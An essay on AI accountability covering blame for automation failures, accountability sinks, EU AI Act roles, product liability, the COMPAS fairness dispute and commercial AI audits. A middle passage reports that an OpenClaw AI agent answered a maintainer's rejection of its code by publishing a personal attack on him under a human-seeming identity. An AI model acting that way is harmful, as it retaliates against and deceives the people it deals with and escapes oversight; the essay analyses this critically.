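Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which caused a stall. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. The two pilots at the controls then pulled in opposite directions, and the design gave neither any sign of what the other was doing. The nose rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid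 and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, although Airbus knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them on this type of aircraft. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes or that they had enough information to recover. She argues that the system had left them badly prepared to use that information, partly because pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot lose practice in flying.

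Certifying the autopilot made the pilots' position worse. Under the rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covered the handover from autopilot to pilot, which is where Flight 447 went wrong. Because the autopilot had met its standard, only the pilots were left to blame. An AI audit could have the same effect. If an auditor certifies a scoring tool on the assumption that a recruiter will catch its mistakes, every uncaught mistake becomes the recruiter's fault, even if the recruiter has too many CVs to check each one carefully.

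Elish relied on a few famous accidents and mainly American press coverage, so her work doesn't show how often operators take the blame for a system's failure. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. This suggests that investigating the whole system before blaming the operator is a practical safeguard.

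### Accountability sinks

In other cases nobody is held responsible. Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, calls the systems that absorb the blame accountability sinks. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on the book, gives the example of a hotel company whose head office cuts cleaning staff to save money. When a guest's room isn't ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but can't hire a cleaner, and the guest can't reach the manager who made the cut. Davies says a sink must "break a link", so that the experience of the person affected never reaches those who run the system.

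Davies also proposes a law of accountability, under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that standard the hotel clerk isn't accountable for the missing room, and neither were the Idaho officials who reviewed complaints about care allowances without the authority to question the formula. An appeals process can therefore be part of the accountability sink, when the people who answer complaints can't change the formula that produced the decisions.

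A forum post, also called *Accountability sinks*, describes a cargo of 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam without import papers in April 1999. The airport couldn't send them on to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error and return them to Beijing, so staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder.

In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers build some accountability sinks to protect themselves, while others arise unintentionally from making decisions on a large scale. He uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show how hard it can be to name a culprit afterwards. The company that made the rocket boosters set aside warnings about rubber seals in the cold. The company and NASA also communicated poorly about the risk, NASA had stopped treating every concern as a reason to abort a launch, and competition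 for funding had pushed it to keep a busy schedule. All four explanations can be true, so an investigator who chooses one is also choosing whom to blame.

This suggests that investigating harder after each failure may not settle who is responsible, which is a good argument for deciding beforehand who will have to answer. Under Davies's law, that person should have the power to change the system. Otherwise the organisation will only have appointed another "crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not control.

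### OpenClaw and the claim that nothing can be done

Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability. In such an arrangement, nobody can explain what happened, submit to judgement and face consequences.

The study began with a search that returned 472 publications, of which 15 were selected for close analysis. It then re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 working on the social side of AI. It identified 20 conditions in nine categories. Three categories concern institutions: too many actors, actors who cannot be sanctioned, and rules that are unclear or unknown. Three concern technology: systems that nobody can explain or trace, systems without moral capacities, and systems that change or act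 too fast for people to oversee. The other three concern attitudes: shifting the blame, describing AI as beyond control, and putting profit first.

The team marked 20 interview passages about people who did not know, or had no contact with, the standards meant to govern their work, but found none in the 15 papers. These counts don't measure how common the problem is, and the interviews were originally about AI accountability more broadly. But they suggest that new standards may achieve little if the people they cover don't know the existing ones.

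Nguyen and colleagues turned each condition into a question and applied all 20 questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a well-known Python library, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a blog, and it had accounts on X and the code-sharing site GitHub under a human-seeming identity. For more than a week, no one could identify the person who ran it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

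The team detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The program had hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and a licence that disclaimed all liability. Another company supplied the language model, and other people wrote the plug-ins. The agent posted an apology but immediately went on submitting code to other projects. In its three public sources, the team found no evidence of the other three conditions: excessive deference to the machine, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and the pursuit of profit.

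The score of 17 is less informative than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw partly because it was the most autonomous agent system on public record, and they did not apply the questions to an ordinary system for comparison. At least two of the questions, whether a system has the characteristics of a person who can bear accountability and whether it can learn from consequences, would count against any current AI system. That includes the pymetrics hiring tool, even though the company behind it submitted to an audit. Nguyen and colleagues also recorded a lack of legal personhood because nobody had pursued a legal remedy, which doesn't show that nobody could have.

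Nguyen and colleagues use "regardless of effort" to mean that no effort can achieve accountability while the current arrangement stays as it is, though changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. An organisation can fix some conditions with existing measures, such as giving a named person responsibility. Most conditions need new rules, different liability or different commercial incentives, which the people who benefit from the current arrangement may resist. Accountability is impossible under any arrangement only when someone is trying to hold the AI system itself to account.

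The strongest version of the claim is true but matters little in practice. Bovens's definition never required the AI system to be the actor, so software's inability to feel remorse doesn't remove an accountable party. For the other conditions, most reformers use "effort" to mean changing the arrangement. In the OpenClaw case, a rule requiring every agent to be registered to a person would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to on the first day.

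The narrower claim is still useful because it shows where more checking would be wasted. An auditor could have tested the OpenClaw agent for months and learned a lot about its behaviour without finding out who was running it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to settle responsibility in advance by attaching duties to roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the bookkeeper's case, the vendor would be the provider of the hiring tool, the employer the deployer, and the model developer the provider of a general-purpose model. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants.

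The provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, while the deployer has duties concerning how it is used. Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*, a law firm's guide, explains that a deployer's staff need enough training to interpret and question the output. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* says that rejected applicants may have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation could be the bookkeeper's first chance to learn that she was rejected because of a score.

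According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Since an amendment in July 2026, that help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A provider must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and assistance it needs. In the bookkeeper's case, the vendor could use that agreement to get answers from the model developer.

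The original provider is exempt from giving this help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the employer cancels the vendor's contract and has a recruiter paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot for ranking, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the chatbot's terms prohibit such uses, its maker does not have to share its documentation. A small firm could then have all the provider's duties while knowing less about the system than anyone else involved. The rule still makes someone responsible, and it may deter the firm from using the chatbot at all.

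The law leaves another gap when a company modifies a general-purpose model without changing it enough to create a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, found that neither the Act nor the accompanying guidelines specified who had to make sure that such a modification complied. As a result, nobody may update the model's documentation. If the bookkeeper's vendor had made such a modification, the published description might no longer match the model that scored her.

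The high-risk duties would not help her yet. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The earlier date covers hiring tools and other sensitive uses listed in the Act, and the later one covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until the duties apply, a vendor and an employer in the EU can settle most of these questions by contract, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

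### Liability without fault

Strict liability is another way to deal with the problem of many hands. It makes a company pay for harm its product causes, even if nobody proves that the company was careless. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* supports this approach for a range of harms with many contributors. When the law requires proof of fault, victims who can't show who was to blame bear the cost themselves, as though they had been unlucky. Strict liability moves that cost to the companies best placed to prevent the harm and gives them a reason to take great care.

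Making developers pay for harm whether or not they knew of the danger could also remove their reason for not looking too closely. Ignorance would no longer protect them, and an audit would help them find expensive defects early.

The EU has gone some way in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December. The directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. That exemption might cover parts of a project like OpenClaw.

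Under the directive, a patient whose tumour was missed by the imaginary skin cancer detector would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. If she showed that her claim was plausible, the court could order the company to disclose evidence, and it would presume a defect if the company refused. The court would also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the patient showed that what she alleged was likely. The company could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

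The directive also leaves the companies to divide responsibility among themselves. If both the maker of the detector and the supplier of a faulty component are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. Neither can use a contract to escape liability to her. A company also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It can't avoid liability for those defects by arguing that the product was fine when it was sold.

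But the "bugs" barrier partly remains. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one missed tumour may not prove that a detector advertised as 94% accurate is defective. A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so the company can't rely on its own failure to look. The defence could still matter a good deal for new kinds of AI whose failures experts don't yet understand.

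The bookkeeper could not claim compensation under the directive for losing her chance of a job. It covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, but not lost opportunities or unfair treatment. She would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination, and would first need to find out that career gaps were penalised.

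Goetze (2022) argues that if an autonomous system causes harm that no human is to blame for, a liability scheme that makes somebody pay is a workaround, and the choice of who pays is arbitrary. Goetze prefers to start from cases where one agent is in some sense responsible for another's behaviour. The objection to liability schemes is stronger when the law picks a company mainly because it can afford to pay than when it picks the company that could have prevented the harm, because that company's control over the product is a reason for choosing it.

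There are also practical objections. The software industry has long argued that legal burdens would stifle innovation. A small firm may be unable to pay for harm caused by a product it built on someone else's model. Nguyen and colleagues warn that relying heavily on sanctions can discourage people from engaging with accountability before anything goes wrong, and recommend rewards as well. A company that expects to pay regardless may also prefer to settle quietly and treat the payment as a cost of doing business.

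That last possibility shows the main weakness of liability as a form of accountability. As Nissenbaum and her colleagues point out, a victim can receive compensation without an explanation. The patient might get her money and never learn why the detector missed her tumour, and the clinic might go on using it. She would also need a forum that could question the company and require it to change the product.

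## The view that technical checks leave out social and ethical harm

Critics of purely technical checks think that much of the harm from AI comes from how organisations use it, while most audits and evaluations measure only the software. Suppose the patient with the missed tumour did get a forum that could question the company. If the forum's members asked only how accurate the detector was, the company could truthfully answer 94%, and they might never learn that the clinic had stopped asking doctors to check patients the detector had cleared.

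A hypothetical welfare office uses a model to choose which claims to investigate. Of the people the model flags, 80% turn out to have broken the rules, and an auditor confirms that the figure is the same for every ethnic group. But the office stops paying people on the day the model flags them, and an investigation takes eight weeks. If the model flags 1,000 people a year, 200 honest claimants go eight weeks without payments. The auditor has made no mistake, deeper access to the model wouldn't help, and it is clear who is responsible. The office could prevent most of the harm by paying people until the investigation ends, but someone who tests only the model has no reason to suggest it.

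Even a model that never made a mistake would cause harm if the office's rules were cruel, because it would apply them more thoroughly. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the tech industry, quotes Sean McDonald and Ben Gansky, who worry that work on algorithmic fairness keeps people from asking, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

### Five abstraction traps

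Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that this habit, called abstraction, misleads people who try to make software fair. In their view, fairness is a property of a court or a hiring process, not of the tool inside it. They warned researchers who design fair algorithms about five traps, and auditors who borrow those researchers' metrics can fall into them too.

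The framing trap is to leave out the people who act on a tool's output. Suppose a tool labels 30 of every 100 defendants as high-risk among both Black and white defendants, and a judge detains everyone labeled high-risk unless she decides to trust them. If she trusts 3 of the 30 Black defendants and 15 of the 30 white defendants, she detains 27 Black defendants and 15 white defendants. An auditor who checked only the tool's labels would find equal rates and miss the disparity in detention.

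People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting it doesn't fit. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. The sepsis model had a similar problem, since it needed a very different alarm threshold at each hospital. Amsterdam corrected a welfare model for bias but found bias in a live trial.

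The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Under US law, applying the four-fifths rule is only the first of three steps in a dispute over an employer's test, so an auditor who reports only the impact ratio leaves out the other two. If the test fails the rule, the employer can try to show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused to use an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

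A new tool can also change the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges might defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness is relevant to only one purpose of punishment, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges may start to give less weight to rehabilitation because it has no score.

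Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider doing without the technology. Courts use some risk tools to predict which defendants will miss a hearing. Selbst and colleagues suggest asking whether missing a hearing is partly a sign of being poor. If it is, paying defendants' bus fares might do more good than improving the predictions, but an auditor hired to test the predictions is unlikely to propose this.

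Selbst and colleagues made their case with examples and theory, so they don't show how often each trap does damage. They accept that nobody can model a whole society, and advise including at least one social element along with the technical one. For a court, that could mean checking the judge's decisions as well as the scores.

### Capability, human interaction and wider effects

An auditor who wants to avoid these traps still needs to know what to measure. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. The researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

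They used misinformation as their main example. At the capability layer, evaluators test how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe the statements, which depends on who is reading, why they are reading, and whether a label identifies the text as AI-generated. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news. Those effects depend partly on whether a country has fact-checking institutions. A model that rarely produces false statements could therefore do more damage in one setting than a model that often produces them does in another.

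The same layers apply to the bookkeeper whose CV scored 64. The software's impact ratios belong to the capability layer, and whether a recruiter opens a low-scoring CV belongs to the human interaction layer. The systemic effect depends on how many employers use the same software. If ten employers judged her independently and each had a 60% chance of rejecting her, the chance of all ten rejecting her would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If all ten relied on one vendor's score and the same cut-off, it would be 60%. An auditor who visited any one of the ten could find the same impact ratio in both cases.

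Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Even the 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups were incomplete. Several tests for discrimination covered binary gender or skin colour, and the collection left out disability, age, religion and social class.

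That survey is now three years old. Researchers still use the framework, for example in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), but auditors' habits seem to have changed less. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) criticized official efforts to set audit standards for still concentrating on evaluating models. One reason is probably that the outer layers are hard to study. Weidinger and colleagues admit that societies are complex and noisy, and that a system's direct effects may not be known until people are using it.

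### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 two sides applied different fairness tests to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and reached opposite conclusions. ProPublica counted nine US states where courts were giving judges scores from tools of this kind at sentencing.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used two years of scores that reporters obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The last row of the table comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which reanalysed the data.

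| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders who got a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders who got a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica based its finding of bias on the first row, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that such a score meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% and 59% of the people who got one reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that each score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

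Chouldechova showed that both sets of figures could be correct, and that the gap ProPublica found followed from the equality Northpointe was defending. Her result is a single equation, which holds for each group separately:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly labels high-risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it wrongly labels low-risk.

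Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool labels 350 of them high-risk. Those 350 must be 60% of everyone with the label, so the tool also labels about 233 people who do not reoffend, or 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool labels 210 of them high-risk. It also wrongly labels 140 people, or 20% of the 700 non-reoffenders.

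This can happen without anyone cheating and without the tool using data on race. If the base rates differ and some labels are wrong, a tool with the same PPV for both groups can't also have the same FPR and FNR for both. If the error rates were equal instead, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30%, 78% of the people labelled high-risk in one group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the other. Judges would then be wrong to treat the label as meaning the same thing for both groups.

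The base rate isn't neutral either, because ProPublica's data recorded arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's base rate partly measures policing. Chouldechova's equation can't correct for this because it takes the base rate as given.

### Choosing a metric is an ethical choice

Mathematics can't settle which measure should have been equal across groups for COMPAS, because the choice determines who bears the tool's mistakes. A judge may care most about how likely a person labeled high-risk is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend will care about the chance of getting that label anyway. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

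The right choice also depends on the consequences of each error. Selbst and colleagues compare criminal courts with hiring, where software screens CVs. If the software wrongly lets a weak candidate through, the employer wastes an hour on an interview, but a good candidate who is wrongly rejected has no further chance. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone in jail.

Even a single cut-off contains a moral judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone else. To minimise total harm, a court should flag anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + r), where r is that ratio. With a ratio of 2.6 the cut-off is 28%, and with a ratio of 15 it is about 6%, which would probably flag almost everyone in Broward County. A statistician can calculate the cut-off for each ratio, but not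 how many days in jail for a harmless person are worth one prevented burglary.

The impact ratio, which New York City requires auditors of hiring tools to calculate, also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are a perfect 1. But Black women are selected only two-thirds as often as white women.

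Some tests don't measure what their names suggest. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test of harmful stereotypes in language models that included "Norwegian" and "salmon" among its pairs of associated words.

### HireVue's commissioned audit

A narrow test does more damage when a company presents it as a broad assurance. HireVue sells video interview software. In 2019, AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). To build trust, the company hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

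ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's product, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software turned recorded answers and games into scores for qualities such as adaptability. The top-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the bottom-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. Besides calculating ratios, ORCAA interviewed a HireVue client and organisations that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and asked each how the algorithm could fail them.

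ORCAA wrote in its report that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use it examined was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or job performance for a particular client. It checked whether the scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, not whether high scorers became good employees. ORCAA also took HireVue's word that the company had made the promised fixes.

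One of those fixes shows how a company can close a gap in a metric without anyone knowing whether the change helped. HireVue used to have a human score about 5% of videos, mostly because the software had too little to work with. Minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know", so their videos went to a human more often. HireVue removed the difference by letting the algorithm score short answers too. ORCAA's report has no figures on whether those candidates then got more interviews or fewer.

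HireVue published the result of ORCAA's audit in January 2021. In a post titled *Industry leadership*, the company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". She called the audited assessment "representative" and left out ORCAA's caveats. On the same day, the company announced that it was dropping visual analysis from new models, a change it had begun before the audit.

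Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected in *Fast Company* that HireVue was using the audit as if it had cleared its algorithms of bias (his article also appeared as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021)). In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, he concluded from early audits of hiring tools that auditing would not produce accountability on its own. HireVue told The Markup, for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), that it had worked with ORCAA to choose a representative use that overlapped substantially with most candidates' experience. That seems inconsistent with ORCAA's own caveat. ORCAA seems to have been careful and honest about the audit's scope, and most of the fault lies in how HireVue described the audit.

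### Clearview AI's accuracy claim

Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, similarly claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", using a test borrowed from the ACLU, a critic of the technology, that had embarrassed Amazon in 2018. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that the claim did not address where Clearview got its pictures of faces, an issue that had already led to legal action in several places. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined the company more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data on people in the UK, and Clearview appealed.

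The ACLU designed its test to expose false matches, which can lead the police to the wrong person. But for someone who objects to being in the database at all, a perfectly accurate system is worse, because it will find them every time.

### The case for technical tests

Defenders of technical tests can say that people misused the numbers in these cases, and that such tests have advantages nothing else has yet matched. One is that other people can repeat them. Flores and colleagues, and Chouldechova, could argue with ProPublica because they could recalculate the error rates. If ProPublica had published only its reporters' impression that the tool was unjust, Northpointe could have dismissed it as an opinion.

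Tests also allow comparison. Although Weidinger and colleagues are interested in context, they want evaluations to be more standardised, because developers run different tests and their results can't be compared. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had long run a regular test of face recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. An outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to such differences in 2018. When NIST measured them, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The old test had missed a serious social harm, and NIST corrected the omission with a better technical test.

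Clear standards are also easier to enforce. ORCAA made this point about the four-fifths rule, which it contrasted with the grey areas in the rest of its work. Raji, Xu and colleagues found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed in other fields had specific standards, such as the federal rules for organic food. They compared broad AI audits to the audits companies buy of their environmental and social record. Those audits cover everything from global warming to executive pay, and can turn into "cheap talk" because nobody is sure what the auditor checked.

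Software may also be easier to examine than the people it replaces. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Fortune, 2021) reports that, according to HireVue, only about 20% of its customers used the automated scoring, while the rest had people review the videos. ORCAA could test the scoring because HireVue had documented its models and procedures, but few employers could produce similar documentation of how their recruiters judge candidates.

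### The trouble with broader audits

Critics of technical tests often ask for "socio-technical" audits, which cover the people and institutions around a system as well as the software. The AI Now Institute shares their criticism of technical tests, but argued in 2023 that these broader audits had not moved from theory to practice and that their benchmarks tended to be vague. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo audits that cover "systemic risks to fundamental rights". AI Now warned that such a broad phrase lets whoever does the audit concentrate on the issues that threaten them least. O'Neil herself has said she would never take on an audit of Facebook, because its harms are too diffuse.

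AI Now also objects that broader audits often rely on the people a system has harmed, since they know what it does to a neighbourhood or a group of claimants. A company may ask these people to work unpaid while it keeps the power to decide, and their participation may then make its product look legitimate. The institute fears that such audits take the place of firm rules about what companies may do.

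It is more positive about inspections in which a regulator asks whether a company broke a clearly stated rule, as Australia's competition authority did with the travel website Trivago. The aim is narrow, but the regulator can examine a wide range of evidence, including testimony from executives. This suggests that critics and defenders of technical tests disagree less than they seem to. An auditor can measure something precise outside the software, such as the number of weeks that honest claimants went unpaid in the invented welfare office. That figure would be as easy to repeat and compare as an error rate, and the office could collect it from its own records without asking the claimants to do anything.

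## The view that audits lack independence and consequences

If the invented welfare office hired its own auditor, it could leave out of the contract any count of the weeks that honest claimants went without money. Even if the auditor did count them, the office could withhold the report, or publish it and go on stopping payments. On this view, who pays the auditor and what follows a bad result matter more than what the auditor knows, who is responsible for the system or how much the audit covers.

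This view is appealing partly because it can explain much of the problems the other three views describe. Auditors often know too little because the company decides what to show them, and they often examine too little because the company wrote their contract. Responsibility also stays vague more easily when nobody faces a penalty. A firm that expects to be penalized for a failure will want to settle in advance who is responsible for it.

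### What the audited company controls

A company that commissions an audit usually chooses the auditor, and the choice alone can distort the result. Suppose a hiring tool has a serious flaw, and any competent auditor has an 80% chance of finding and reporting it. If a regulator assigned a single auditor, that auditor would miss the flaw 20% of the time. If the company instead commissions five audits under confidentiality agreements, it can publish only the most favourable. As long as each auditor's chance of missing the flaw doesn't depend on what the others find, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if all five auditors are honest and careful. Few companies would pay for five full audits, but a company can get some of the same effect for nothing by avoiding auditors with a reputation for harsh reports.

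Auditors also compete for clients. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working auditor warns that those who do the job properly can be undercut by those who don't. If a two-week audit satisfies customers as well as a six-month one, a careful auditor will struggle to charge for the extra time.

The audited company usually sets the scope as well. Birhane and colleagues note that HireVue decided what ORCAA would examine in its interview software and how much would change as a result. HireVue decided to drop facial analysis only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

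Restricting access to data can also limit an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed people who work on AI audits and found that 58% of commissioned auditors lacked necessary access to data or technical parts of the system. No in-house auditor reported that problem.

Companies can also restrict who reads the result. HireVue required readers of ORCAA's final report to accept a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics was far more open, and its auditors presented their full methods and results at an academic conference. But Pymetrics had funded the audit, and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers therefore objected in an open letter when the company marketed the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit".

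A company can also refuse to have an audit. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that lawyers would block in-house audits to maintain "plausible deniability around harm". The head of in-house audits at a social media company had heard firms say that if they investigated their data, they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

### Audit-washing

Goodman and Trehu (2022) argue in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that an inadequate audit, or one without a clear standard, can give a company credit for work it hasn't done, much like a polluter that advertises a trivial green gesture. The public may be worse off than with no audit, because the clean report draws attention away from the harm.

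One of Goodman and Trehu's examples is the outside assessment of a company's privacy programme that the FTC often requires when it settles a privacy case. These assessments measure the company against its own goals, which makes them easier to pass than an audit against someone else's standard. Research they cite by Chris Hoofnagle showed that passing these assessments had little to do with good privacy practice. One of Google's assessments suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts ruled against the company several times, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping laws.

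Facebook's civil rights audit is harder to classify. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned it in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, described Facebook's decision to keep up certain posts by President Trump as a serious setback for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. A year later, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen renewed criticism of the same shortcomings.

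The audit did have some effect, and Murphy later wrote that Facebook's crisis had overshadowed important results. But the company could still choose which recommendations to follow, even though it had hired auditors who were willing to embarrass it. Independence and consequences are therefore separate problems, since hiring an honest auditor does not ensure that a company acts on the findings.

### What happened after past audits

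Birhane and colleagues looked for evidence of what audits had changed. They compared 341 academic papers on audits, published at computing conferences and related venues between 2018 and 2022, with examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. The effects of the academic work were often unclear. Academics mostly tested systems for bias and published the results, but rarely demanded specific changes. Among papers about a particular product, model or algorithm, only 14% used the word "accountability" in the abstract.

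Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped lead to a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing adverts. They also helped end the use of an algorithm that had favoured rich patients in cities when allocating liver transplants.

Campaigners and lawyers often got results by suing or threatening to sue. The ACLU won an injunction against the cuts that Idaho's care formula produced. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped overturn an algorithm that graded British school-leavers and halt another that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Birhane and colleagues found little clear effect from the consultancies that companies hire.

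The pattern fits the view, but the comparison was uneven because the academic papers came from a broad search, while the journalism came from two of the most prominent outlets in the field. A fairer test would include investigations that everyone ignored and count the flaws that companies quietly fixed after confidential audits, though outsiders can't know how many there were.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that the type of auditor mattered less than the audit's aims, its target and how the auditor communicated the findings. Audits had more effect when the auditor named a particular company and asked for something specific. A contractor may therefore achieve more than an outsider if the contractor's complaint is more precise.

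Auditors' own accounts are more direct evidence about consequences. Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI audits, interviewed 10 leading figures and surveyed 152 people, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit. Of these auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make. Asked what they needed but lacked, 65% said a commitment to fix problems within a set time, 53% said the power to require changes before release, and only 35% said access to the system's technical inputs.

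If ignorance were the main obstacle, access would probably have ranked higher on that list. But auditors can't easily report what they haven't noticed, and only 43 people answered the question. The 80% figure also doesn't distinguish an auditor who had one recommendation in twenty rejected from one whom every client ignored, and some of the rejected recommendations may have been bad.

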